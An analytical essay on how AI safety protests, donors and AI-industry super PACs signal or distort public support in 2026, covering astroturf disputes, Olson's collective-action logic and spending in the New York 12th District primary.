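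The marches have been small. About 60 people protested outside Google DeepMind's London offices in June 2025, and about 200 marched past the San Francisco offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI in March 2026. Committed activists could account for nearly everyone in crowds of that size. It is harder to attribute the turnout of about 1,000 at PauseAI's London rally in November 2026 to committed activists alone. An official who had expected 200 activists would next ask whether the other 800 or so people were new to the cause or had come from other campaigns. *Loud and Clear* (2017), a study of protest and congressional attention, argues that protests with a clear, focused message are more likely to affect policy, so a march by a broad coalition may achieve less than its size suggests.

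In September 2025, Guido Reichstadter went without food for about a month outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco. Two men fasted outside Google DeepMind in London, one for a week and the other for 16 days. These hunger strikes are excellent evidence that the three men were sincere and felt strongly, but almost no evidence of how many people share their views. Reichstadter had also occupied the top of a Washington bridge in 2022 to defend abortion rights, so an official might expect him to make sacrifices that others with the same beliefs would not.

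### Disruption and violence

Activists who can't gather a large crowd may be tempted to use more drastic tactics. In *Agenda Seeding* (2020), the political scientist Omar Wasow examined Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. In counties near nonviolent protests, the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5 percent. To estimate the effect of violence, he used rainfall in April 1968, because people riot less when it rains and that month's weather had no other obvious connection to the November election. He found that violent protests probably moved white voters toward the Republicans by 1.5 to 7.9 percent, enough to give Richard Nixon the presidency.

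Violence does not always have this effect. Ryan Enos, Aaron Kaufman and Melissa Sands found in 2019 that voter registration and local support for liberal policies both rose after the 1992 Los Angeles riot. Many local voters already knew about Black residents' long-standing grievances, which may explain some of the difference.

Disruption short of violence can reduce support for the group that carries it out and still increase support for its allies. In experiments published in 2020, Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found that people identified less with protesters who blocked traffic or damaged property, and supported their movement less as a result. But in 2022, Brent Simpson, Willer and Feinberg found that a faction with radical tactics can make a moderate faction in the same movement look more reasonable and increase support for it. StopAI's blockades might therefore turn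 people against StopAI and make them more willing to listen to ControlAI. This requires people to tell the two groups apart, and most have probably heard of neither.

In April 2026, an attacker threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had posted on PauseAI's public Discord server. PauseAI condemned the attack and distanced itself from the suspect.

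Some critics blamed the movement's rhetoric, arguing that if campaigners keep telling people that a few companies may kill everyone on Earth, someone will eventually feel justified in using force. Altman himself called for calmer language. The critics have a point about how campaigners talk about individuals, but their argument does not show that the warnings are false, and it could be used against anyone who warns of a grave danger. A lawful movement also gives frightened people an alternative to force.

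An official can learn from the attack that one person was dangerous, but not how many voters fear AI. Attacks may also make later protests less informative. If moderates stay away because they don't want their neighbors to associate them with arson, the crowd will be mostly people who would have come anyway.

### Why information is not authorization

Campaigners sometimes claim that their numbers amount to a mandate. Ekō's *Say No To Reckless AI* says that a million signatures would be "a powerful public mandate". Signers give a name, an email address and a country, and confirm that they are at least 16, so they need not be eligible to vote anywhere. They endorse human dignity, corporate accountability and technology that serves people, but no particular law. A million such signatures would only give officials a reason to look into what the public wants.

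The California Secretary of State announced that the sponsor of an initiative to create a commission overseeing certain AI companies would need signatures from 546,651 registered voters. Those signatures would only have put the measure on the ballot, where voters who had not signed could vote against it.

Treating protest as authorization would also be unfair to people who find it hard to protest. In *The Democratic Value of Costly Protest*, Gause (2022) asks whether requiring such demanding participation is sustainable, and whether the United States is a functioning democratic republic if disadvantaged people are perhaps well represented only after they protest. If officials had to obey whoever sacrificed the most, a night-shift worker would have to risk her job to get what an ordinary voter gets by voting.

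Information also counts for less once better information is available. If the senator with 1,000 letters from newcomers commissions a good poll and learns that hardly anyone else in her state wants a ban, she should abandon her estimate of 83 percent, and this does not wrong the letter writers. By contrast, a candidate who wins an election on Tuesday takes office even if a poll on Wednesday shows that voters have changed their minds.

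## How funding and organization make a small group louder

Letters, advertisements and lobbying take money and organization, which groups do not have in proportion to their numbers or to how strongly their members feel. The senator who got 1,000 letters would learn less from them if a donor had paid to find and recruit the writers.

### Olson's inequality

The free-rider problem applies to paying for a campaign as well as to marching. The economist Mancur Olson expressed it as an inequality in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Let V be what a law is worth to the whole group that wants it, F the fraction of that benefit that goes to one member, and C the cost of the campaign. A self-interested member will pay for the campaign only if

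F × V > C.

Suppose that five AI companies would together gain $1 billion from defeating a licensing rule, and that a campaign costs $50 million. Even the smallest company would gain $100 million, so any of the five would be willing to pay for the whole campaign. Keeping the rule would be worth $2 billion to the public, but that is only $10 for each of 200 million adults, so none of them would pay for a campaign to keep it.

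The adults could each give a few dollars, but they would face the same problem. If every dollar raises a side's chance of winning by one in 50 million, the largest company gets an expected $8 back for each dollar it spends. An adult who gives $5 gets an expected ten-thousandth of a cent back. The side with twice as much at stake may therefore raise almost nothing.

Olson called a group "privileged" if its members would gain more from the benefit than it would cost them to provide it alone, and "latent" if nobody would notice one member's failure to contribute, according to the study notes in Wikisum's *Olson*. Members of a privileged group may still shirk. If the largest company pays for everything, its four rivals get $600 million for free. Olson (2008) called this pattern the "exploitation of the great by the small" in *collective action*.

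Large groups can sometimes organize by offering selective incentives, benefits that only contributors receive. AARP, which lobbies for older Americans, also gives its members discounts on travel and insurance. PauseAI volunteers get no such discounts, though they may enjoy the company of people who share their fears.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom notes that Olson's theory became known as the "zero contribution thesis", which is too strong. In the laboratory experiments she reviewed, people typically began by giving 40 to 60 percent of their money to a common pool, then gave less as they saw others holding back. The inequality is better at predicting which of two groups will organize first. Protection from superintelligence would benefit everyone on Earth, whether or not they helped win it, so its supporters start at a severe disadvantage against a handful of companies.

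### Patrons

Jack Walker, who had criticized Dahl in 1966, later surveyed American interest groups. He reported in 1983 that nearly nine in ten citizen groups had received outside money to get started, compared with about a third of groups from profit-making industries. The citizen groups' patrons included foundations, rich individuals, other associations and government agencies.

A patron is someone for whom Olson's inequality holds even though it fails for nearly everyone else. A billionaire who cares about strangers' gains a tenth as much as her own would value the licensing rule at about $200 million, four times the cost of the campaign. She can pay for the campaign without asking the 200 million adults for money or finding out whether they agree with her.

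Outside funding is poor evidence that a cause lacks real support, since causes that most Americans now admire had outside funders too. In the 1930s the Garland Fund, a small left-wing foundation, helped pay for the NAACP's legal campaign against segregation. In 1970 the Ford Foundation helped start the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group.

A funder can change what a group does. The political scientist Megan Ming Francis argued in 2019 that the Garland Fund drew the NAACP away from its fight against lynching and mob violence and toward education. Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert found in 1986 that foundations gave to the civil rights movement mostly after protest had surged, and favored professional organizations over grassroots ones.

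### Who gets organized

In *The Semisovereign People* (1960), the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider attacked the idea that competition among groups gives everyone a voice. In the "pluralist heaven", he wrote, "the heavenly chorus sings with a strong upper-class accent." Business owners and educated, prosperous people ran most of the organized groups, and most other citizens belonged to no group that lobbied. He thought private disputes favor the stronger side, so the weaker side should try to draw in bystanders.

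AI campaigners are trying to do this, but Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, describe the movement as an elite-led project that started with a small group of private donors and treated AI as a technical issue. They contrast it with the climate and animal welfare movements, which presented their causes as social problems early on.

Groups may also draw in only the bystanders who are useful to them. Steven Schier's *The Rise of Activation Strategies* (2000) distinguishes mobilization from activation. American parties in the late nineteenth century mobilized, trying to get every possible supporter in a neighborhood to vote. Modern groups activate, using polls, mailing lists and focus groups to find the few people most likely to write, march or give, and leaving everyone else alone.

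Activation saves money, and a group with a small budget has few other options. Schier objects that organizers then present the people they selected as "the people". He cites research by Sidney Verba, Kay Lehman Schlozman and Henry Brady, which found that among participants in political activities, voters differ least from the general public and campaign donors differ most. White and high-income people also report more invitations to take part, so the bias begins before anyone decides whether to act.

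Both sides of the AI dispute use activation. ControlAI's existing subscribers sent 10,000 emails to British politicians. Build American AI, the advocacy arm of the pro-industry super PAC network Leading the Future, has boasted of nearly a million "grassroots" supporters. It built that list through extensive paid advertising, according to Johnston (2026) in *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*.

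### The money behind AI safety advocacy

Over the past decade, rich technology donors have spent hundreds of millions of dollars urging elite institutions to take the risk of extinction from AI seriously, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. Two of the most influential are Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype employee, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Moskovitz gives mainly through Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. The Future of Life Institute has its own fortune. In 2021 the programmer Vitalik Buterin gave it cryptocurrency with a market value of about $665 million, though such a large holding is hard to sell at that price.

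Critics cite much bigger totals. The Bull Moose Project, an "America First" advocacy group, counted $5.9 billion over six years from the effective altruism movement, whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. But that sum includes left-of-center causes and general grantmaking, according to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026), so it is not an estimate of spending on AI advocacy.

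Some of the money pays for expertise inside government. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Open Philanthropy helped start, places fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of AI fellows who worked on issues Congress was about to regulate. Two months later, Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia had supported a similar program run by the American Association for the Advancement of Science. A fellow who drafts a senator's AI bill may have more influence than 1,000 letters, but her presence in the office doesn't show what voters want.

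Donors also pay for persuasion. The Inquirer describes the Frame Fellowship, an eight-week program that required about a dozen experienced content creators to devote 60 percent of their output to AI's effects on society. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects and says it plans to spend $100,000 a month. Open Philanthropy was the largest donor to the Tarbell Center, which places journalism fellows in newsrooms, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*.

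Paid promotion can greatly extend a small group's reach. All the videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026 had drawn just over 8,000 views by April, while a single paid collaboration with a popular creator drew 1.6 million, about 200 times as many. The group also sponsored an episode of Hank Green's *SciShow*, which drew 1.8 million. Green's viewers heard the message because ControlAI paid for it, though Green told the Inquirer that he leans toward thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us".

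David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's AI adviser, blamed "propaganda money" from Open Philanthropy for Americans' distrust of AI. According to Fortune (2025), he cited a poll in which 83 percent of Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39 percent of Americans. The gap is real, but the two countries differ in many ways besides philanthropy. The American figure had also risen from 35 percent in 2022, according to Stanford University's AI Index, so if the donors were trying to make Americans more pessimistic, they had had little success by then.

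Little of the money seems to reach the people who organize rallies. Gates, a former grassroots organizer, says that grassroots groups have been "very underfunded" compared with the rest of AI safety. The claim appears in an appeal for donations, which is a reason for caution, but it fits the small crowds better than the idea of a lavishly paid street movement does.

### Humans First

Humans First is the AI campaign whose backing is most fiercely disputed. NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI* reported that close to 75 New Yorkers, from Trump supporters to progressive environmentalists, attended one of its meetings in a Manhattan church in March 2026. A month later, Humans First relaunched as a group of "grassroots conservatives" under Amy Kremer, a former Tea Party leader who had helped organize the rally near the White House on January 6, 2021. In May, more than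 60 Trump allies signed its letter calling on the government to test and approve the most powerful AI models before release.

Jordan Schachtel, a conservative writer, accuses Humans First of being astroturf, a campaign that hides its sponsors to look like spontaneous citizen action. In The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, he reports that two employees of the Center for AI Safety incorporated the group without advertising their day jobs, and that the center had received more than $12 million from Coefficient Giving. He also says nearly everyone on the group's early Instagram account worked for an allied organization. Sacks shared Schachtel's criticism in a post that drew over 21 million views, and Elon Musk, whose company xAI builds advanced AI, called it "troubling". In *Fake MAGA?*, Berrien later accused Humans First of using a "leftist network" to set up protests against data centers.

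Jeremy Ornstein, an organizer of Humans First, told NBC News that the Center for AI Safety had incubated the group and given it a start-up loan, which the group would repay from donations. Kremer told the Washington Examiner that Moskovitz had not given to the center for several years and that Humans First had become independent before she joined. "We have not taken any money from him," she said. Joe Allen, who had covered AI for Steve Bannon's podcast before joining the group, denied that anyone had recruited him as a stooge.

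Schachtel is right that Humans First began at the center. Ornstein confirmed it, and The New York Times' *From Indiana to Idaho, a Backlash Against A.I. Gathers Momentum* (2026) also reports it. If Schachtel's description of the group's website is accurate, a visitor could not have learned this there, so the complaint about disclosure has some force.

The claim that the support itself is fake is much weaker. Bannon signed the May letter, and according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he had been warning Trump's supporters about AI and jobs for more than a year. Schachtel himself writes that the organizers "didn't build" the conservatives' views but "harvested them." Most political organizing works this way, by finding people who already agree and giving them something to do.

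Kremer explained the relaunch by saying that the left and the right were too different for a joint group to work, which may be true. But there is no sign that anyone consulted the people who came to the church in March. If a few leaders can turn a cross-party movement into a conservative one within a month, it is hard to say whom the group represented before or represents now.

### Industry front groups

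In the best-known industry case, Common Sense Media (2026), a children's advocacy group, announced on January 9, 2026, that it and OpenAI had merged their rival California ballot measures into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. OpenAI pledged $10 million to promote it. Some child safety groups opposed the measure, and in March EPIC (2026), a privacy organization, joined others in asking OpenAI to withdraw it. They objected that the measure would limit families' ability to sue and let a company write the rules for its own conduct.

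By then the sponsors had put the measure on hold and turned to the state legislature. A new group, the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, asked child safety groups to endorse its policy priorities. Wikipedia's *Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition* says that the first outreach emails about the ballot measure had not mentioned OpenAI. The San Francisco Standard found that lawyers working for OpenAI had founded the coalition, according to Futurism's *Open Secrets*. It also found that OpenAI was the coalition's only funder, according to Slashdot's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements For AI Sneakily Backed By OpenAI*. One nonprofit leader said the discovery left "a very grimy feeling", according to Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI*.

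Although OpenAI could fairly answer that anyone who followed the news knew it supported the act, a local television report quoted in the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *OpenAI Joins Coalition to Help Keep Kids Safe When Using Artificial Intelligence* described the company as "joining" the coalition, which suggests that parents and teachers had organized first. A legislator who saw a list of child safety groups would likewise have assumed that they had come together by themselves and given their agreement more weight than it deserved.

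The news site Acutus is a cruder case. In April 2026, someone using the name Michael Chen and claiming to be a reporter for the site emailed the general counsel of Encode, an advocacy group with roots in youth activism, and offered a written interview full of loaded questions. Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project, a group that investigates AI companies, could find no such reporter. He ran the site's 94 articles through an AI-writing detector, which classified 69 percent as fully AI-generated and three as human work. The site's public code included a button for generating a story and a field for instructing an "AI interviewer". The operators published 42 of the articles even though an automated reviewer had marked them as needing revision.

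Johnston traced Acutus to Novus Public Affairs, a Republican public relations firm, because Novus's president had promoted the site and its articles often favored the firm's clients. One of those clients is Targeted Victory, a consulting firm whose chief executive co-founded Leading the Future. There is strong evidence that Acutus misled its readers and sources, but only circumstantial evidence that Leading the Future paid for it. Futurism's *Pressing Matter* calls the links "not a smoking gun". Novus has other clients, and only about 15 percent of the articles concerned AI.

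Leading the Future and OpenAI both distanced themselves from the site, which had published nothing new since the exposure, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026). Few people had read the site. The financial ties between the two organizations are also disputed. Leading the Future says it has never received money from OpenAI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, did donate to the group, but OpenAI says he did so in a personal capacity. However, the director of Build American AI named OpenAI as one of his four funders in a text message quoted in Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*.

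### Leicht's case against building a movement

The policy writer Anton Leicht predicted much of the trouble over Humans First. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025), he urged funders to stay away from attempts to create a popular movement, though he wants AI safety policy to succeed.

Leicht argues that movements need simple demands that last, while good AI policy keeps changing with the technology. If campaigners had organized in 2023 around a pause at the level of GPT-4, or a training threshold of 10²⁵ operations, their demand would have been unworkable two years later. The Sanders bill would impose its pause at exactly 10²⁵ operations. Road safety campaigners can move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone can count the deaths, but nobody can observe the risk of extinction falling. He therefore expects an AI safety movement to cling to outdated demands or drift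 toward more popular causes, such as jobs, the environment and hostility to big companies.

Leicht also thinks that building a movement would discredit support that already exists. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed freeze on state AI laws. He believes senators did so partly because they took opposition to the freeze for genuine popular feeling. He writes that they care about the larger mood that 5,000 activists seem to reveal, not about the activists' own votes. If a foundation recruited those activists, they would be much weaker evidence of that mood.

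Leicht also expects protesters to damage the reputation of moderate groups, because he doubts that people will tell the two apart when the same donors fund both. He prefers narrow groups with their own constituencies, such as Encode for young people, and suggests similar groups for workers or artists.

Katja Grace, an AI researcher, disagrees with Leicht about the danger. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), she writes that "getting the public involved is not very dangerous", and that the harm from too much regulation would be tiny compared with the harm from too little. This answers Leicht only if one already accepts that the danger from AI is extreme. Her proposal in *Memo* (2026) for a new group, Firebell, responds to his worry about drift. Members would endorse one short statement that AI is an emergency and a dire threat to humanity, and then spread the word. A single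 statement is easier to keep to than a program, but members could not use it to decide which bill to support.

A different answer is that agreement achieves little without pressure. Wiblin (2026), in *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, argues that large majorities already want AI developed more carefully but do not yet consider it extremely important, and that politicians would act if voters did. The arithmetic of single-issue voting supports him. Leicht's narrow groups could supply some single-issue voters, though a group for illustrators may be satisfied with a copyright law.

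Opponents will probably allege astroturfing whatever the campaigners do. Sacks complained of propaganda money in November 2025, months before he attacked Humans First. Walker's figures also suggest that a cause that refuses patrons will usually have no organization, while the companies on the other side don't have this problem. Leicht's objection is therefore strongest against groups incubated in secret. If a group names its founders and funders on its first day, senators still have a reason to discount its crowds, but opponents have no hidden backers to expose.

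### Telling support from amplification

Two groups each spend $2 million a year on an AI bill. One has 40,000 members who pay $50 each. The other has 2,000 members who pay $50 each and a donor who gives the remaining $1.9 million. Both groups can hire the same lobbyists and buy the same advertisements, so a senator may think they are equally popular. But without the donor, the second group could spend only $100,000, a twentieth as much.

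To make that comparison, the senator has to know who pays for the campaign, so disclosure comes first. The disclosure also has to reach the people the campaign is trying to influence while the campaign is still running. The AI safety side has failed here too. The election group Public First routed $2 million through a Latino-focused PAC, according to Transformer's *An AI safety group hid its election spending through a Latino-focused PAC*.

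She should then count the people who pay dues rather than total the dollars, because $5 from a night-shift worker may show as much commitment as $500 from an engineer. She should not count email subscribers or people who clicked on an advertisement as members.

If a group claims to speak for its members, they should be able to elect its leaders, vote on its major demands and remove leaders who ignore them. The Sierra Club's members, for example, elect its board. Without such rights, a member who dislikes a new policy can only leave, and the leaders can go on citing everyone who stays as a supporter.

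The hardest test is whether the group would survive without its patron. The Garland Fund closed in 1941, yet the NAACP grew from about 50,000 members in 1940 to about 450,000 in 1946. The fund had evidently helped a cause with deep support of its own. The table applies the tests to the three disputed cases.

| Test | Humans First | Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition | Acutus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
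| Disclosed its funding | Partly: an organizer described the loan to a reporter | Not to all the groups it approached | No |
| Has dues-paying members | Seeks donations; number of payers unknown | None known | No |
| Lets members decide | No sign of a vote on the relaunch | No sign of it | Has no members |
| Survives without its patron | Says it now raises its own money | Unknown | Published nothing after its exposure |

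Failing these tests is weaker evidence against a group than passing them is in its favor. Olson's inequality implies that millions of people may want a law without paying anything to get it, so a short list of dues payers does not show that the public is indifferent. A trade association would pass easily, because its members pay dues, elect the board and will not disappear, but an association of ten companies still represents only ten members, however much they spend.

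AI safety groups may soon have to show whether they can survive without their main patrons. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks what would happen to their funding if the leading AI companies lost about 80 percent of their value within two years. Much of the money comes from those companies' employees and from the OpenAI Foundation, and Chen suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz also have a lot invested in AI. The movement could therefore lose most of its patrons at once in a crash, and its remaining budget would depend on how many ordinary supporters were willing to donate.

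## AI industry super PACs and the groups formed to oppose them

A super PAC does not need ordinary supporters, because a few rich people or companies can pay for all its advertisements. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) describes how this kind of spending has grown since the Supreme Court's 2010 decision in *Citizens United v. FEC*. Senators worry about gun owners because gun owners may switch their votes, but a super PAC's donors have only a few votes, so they pay for advertisements that may change how other people vote.

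### Fairshake's method

The AI industry borrowed its approach from Fairshake, the crypto industry's main super PAC. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, describes the method as raising a huge amount of money and using it to punish candidates who want stricter rules and to support allies and potential allies in both parties.

Fairshake's most famous target was Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio who lost his seat in 2024. The group took credit almost at once. Brown might well have lost anyway, since Donald Trump carried Ohio by 11 points, but the spending could still deter other politicians if they believed it had made the difference. Brian Armstrong, who runs the crypto exchange Coinbase, said that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career."

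A threat like this can work on many more politicians than the super PAC could afford to attack. Suppose that 100 members of the House would each gain half a percentage point at the next election by voting for an AI safety bill. A super PAC has $20 million, enough to attack four of them at $5 million each, and an attack costs its target 3 points. If n members vote for the bill and the super PAC attacks four of them at random, each of the n expects to lose

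3 × 4/n = 12/n points.

Voting for the bill helps a member only if the expected loss, 12/n points, is smaller than the half-point gain, so at least 25 members have to vote for it. Each supporter expects to lose 1.2 points if only ten vote for it, but 0.12 if all 100 do. They would all be better off voting for it together, but a member who expects few others to do so will vote no, and the super PAC then gets its way without spending its $20 million.

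The threat depends on how much an attack hurts. If the target loses only 1 point, nine members are enough to make voting for the bill worthwhile. Brown therefore weakened Fairshake's threat in his next race, when he won Ohio's other Senate seat in 2026 although the crypto industry spent more than $64 million to stop him. That was the most it had ever spent on one race, according to *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026).

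Fairshake's spokesman preferred to cite the network's overall record of 86 winners in 93 races. White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026) reports that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favorite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Fairshake could have lost all 18 and still reported winning 80 percent of its races. It spent $154.5 million, about half of it backing candidates who lost.

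Spending on safe seats is not necessarily wasted. A congresswoman who is certain to win hardly needs $300,000 of friendly advertisements, but she learns from them that the group sees her as an ally and has money to spend.

### Leading the Future

Josh Vlasto, once Fairshake's chief spokesman, runs Leading the Future with Zac Moffatt, a Republican consultant. Its biggest donors are OpenAI president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose firm has invested in OpenAI. Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems' AI problem* also names the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale. The network has one super PAC for each party, Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans.

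Leading the Future says its mission is to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or help China gain superiority in AI, and the politicians who support them, according to WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026). In practice, it wants a single national framework that would override state AI laws. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, reports the industry's argument that 50 sets of rules would slow development and give China an edge. A company that sells the same model in every state can reasonably object to conflicting rules. Overriding state laws would resolve that objection whether the national rules were strict or almost empty, and the network's critics say it wants them almost empty.

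Leading the Future's funding has caused trouble inside OpenAI. The super PAC had said that the Brockmans would give $50 million, half in 2025 and half in 2026. In June, Brockman told OpenAI's staff that he had given $25 million, had no plans to give more and felt terrible about the distraction, according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026). Ten days earlier, OpenAI had announced that no outside political group spoke for it. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) attributes Brockman's reversal to pressure from the staff.

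Some of the staff went further in July, Stan reports, and together promised more than $200,000 to the Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC for stronger AI regulation that Democratic organizers founded with support from tech workers. The employees' pledge was less than 1 percent of what Brockman had already given, so if they did change his mind, it was probably because OpenAI needs them.

### Public First

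Two former congressmen, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First in 2025 to counter Leading the Future. Public First supports transparency requirements for the leading AI companies and limits on exports of advanced chips, and it opposes overriding state laws without adequate federal safeguards. Its network consists of a nonprofit, Public First Action, and three super PACs. Jobs and Democracy backs Democrats, Defending Our Values backs Republicans, and Public First PAC supports both.

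Anthropic, OpenAI's chief rival, gave the nonprofit $20 million in February 2026. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) reports that Anthropic's gifts had reached $40 million by November. Anthropic barred the network from spending the money on federal elections. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million directly to Public First PAC. The super PAC, however, could spend that money on campaigns.

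The restriction on Anthropic's gifts matters less than it seems. Suppose a nonprofit has $10 million from other donors and needs $5 million for salaries, polling and policy work, leaving $5 million for elections. If a company then gives it $5 million on condition that none of it goes to elections, the nonprofit can cover those expenses with the company's money and spend all $10 million from the other donors on elections, doubling its election spending without breaking the condition.

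Those other donors are mostly unknown because the nonprofit does not have to name them. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* noted that Public First Action had passed at least $5.5 million to its super PACs. Anthropic had barred that use of its gift, so the money must have come from other donors, whom Public First Action declined to name. By November, the total had grown to $24.3 million, according to Koltai's figures, with $15.4 million going to Jobs and Democracy, $7.9 million to Defending Our Values and $1 million to Public First PAC.

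A voter who sees an advertisement from Jobs and Democracy cannot find out who paid for most of it, which is embarrassing for a group whose first policy priority is accountability and transparency. The donors may have innocent reasons for staying anonymous, such as working for a company that opposes regulation.

Leading the Future discloses its donors, although its advocacy arm, Build American AI, does not have to. The super PAC is less open about its spending. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that the network routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, and that a watchdog group alleges this broke federal disclosure rules.

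### What the totals count

News reports have given very different figures for AI money in the 2026 elections, depending mostly on the date, which groups they included, and whether they counted money raised or spent. For example, Leading the Future announced more than $100 million at its launch in August 2025, but Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) reported that the group had raised only about half that by the end of the year. Much of the rest must have been pledges, which donors can break, as the Brockmans did.

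*Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) and *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) report total spending by AI super PACs on both sides.

| Date in 2026 | Source | Total | What it counts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 30 | Bloomberg Law | $50.8 million | Raised by Leading the Future and its affiliates |
| June 26 | Rogelberg | Over $50 million | Spent by AI super PACs on all 2026 elections |
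| July 14 | WYSU | Over $75 million | Raised by Leading the Future |
| July 14 | WYSU | $43.3 million | Spent by AI super PACs on congressional races |
| September 29 | Campaign Legal Center | Over $180 million | Given by AI companies, executives and investors to groups on both sides |
| October 29 | Sledge | $50.7 million | Spent by the two main networks on primaries |
| November 2 | Koltai | $125 million | Received by Leading the Future from the Brockmans, Andreessen, Horowitz and their firm |
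| November 5 | Stan | $79 million | Spent by AI super PACs on 68 House and Senate seats |

The best figure for spending on Congress is $79 million. This is consistent with White's count of $250 million from the crypto and AI industries together, of which $170 million came from crypto, leaving about $80 million from AI.

The $125 million figure for Leading the Future is harder to accept. Koltai reports that it had disbursed about $52 million, and Bot Mutiny reports that the group's whole network had $34 million in hand in October. These add up to $86 million, about $39 million short. The Brockmans' $25 million plus $25 million each from Andreessen and Horowitz come to $75 million, which matches the July total. The other $50 million could be a separate gift from Andreessen and Horowitz's firm, or it could be the two founders' gifts counted again under the firm's name, which would more than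 account for the gap.

### Advertisements about other subjects

Leading the Future paid for one online advertisement saying that Ben McAdams, a Democrat in Utah, "fought back against MAGA," and another calling Chris Gober, a Republican in Texas, a "MAGA warrior." Koltai, who examined more than 300 online video campaigns, found that in Texas, Public First's super PACs similarly varied their treatment of Trump to suit their audience. None of these advertisements mentions AI.

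Many voters distrust AI, but few choose a candidate because of it. Rogelberg cites research by the Democratic data scientist David Shor's firm, which found that AI had risen in importance more than any other issue but still ranked only 29th out of 39. A super PAC that wants to elect McAdams will therefore advertise on whatever issues move the most votes in his district.

As a result, voters and politicians get different messages from the same spending. Voters in Utah hear that McAdams stands up to Trump, while McAdams can look up who paid for the advertisements and what the funders want from Congress. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive who heads a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a way of "sending a signal to other politicians." If McAdams later votes against an AI bill, he can't cite his victory as evidence that his constituents wanted him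 to, because the advertisements weren't about AI.

One exception was an early advertisement against Alex Bores, a candidate in New York, which warned that state AI laws would create a "chaotic patchwork" and crush innovation. Another was in Kansas, where a conservative group called Alliance for a Better Future ran an advertisement for Senator Roger Marshall that promoted AI and warned that Bernie Sanders and others would regulate it for their own benefit. Marshall lost, but White puts AI groups' spending on that race at $81,000, far too little to show whether the message helped or hurt.

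### The primary in New York's 12th District

Bores is a state assemblyman who helped write the RAISE Act, a New York law that requires AI companies to publish their safeguards and report safety incidents. In October 2025 he entered the Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan, and Leading the Future made him its main target. AI groups opposed to Leading the Future defended him, and the contest became the most expensive fight over AI in any congressional race that year.

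| Source | Groups counted | For Bores | Against Bores | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sledge | Leading the Future and Public First | About $13 million | About $8 million | $21.3 million |
| Stan | Leading the Future and Public First | About $15 million | Over $8.1 million | About $23 million |
| Rogelberg | Leading the Future and all pro-safety super PACs | $19 million | $8 million | $27 million |
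| WYSU | All AI and tech groups | Not given | Not given | Over $29 million |

The two highest totals include spending by other groups, such as crypto billionaire Chris Larsen's super PAC, You Can Push Back, which spent $3.3 million supporting Bores.

Bores lost even though the side that favored regulation appears to have spent between 1.6 and 2.4 times as much as the side that opposed it. He said after the vote that a handful of oligarchs had spent over $10 million to make an example of the race. The larger spending on his side complicates the usual story of a rich industry defeating a lone reformer.

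Micah Lasher, another state assemblyman, won on June 23 with 39 percent of the vote. He had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centers. On election night he said he would not take his cues from either of the two big AI companies on protecting children, jobs and the environment. He also had a wealthy backer in Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor he had once worked for, who contributed $10 million to support him.

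Both sides had reason to be disappointed. Leading the Future had beaten Bores but got a congressman with much the same views on AI. Vlasto said only that the group would keep supporting candidates who favored a national framework with "strong and smart guardrails." According to Kovacevich, Public First had wanted to claim credit for electing a vocal champion of regulation.

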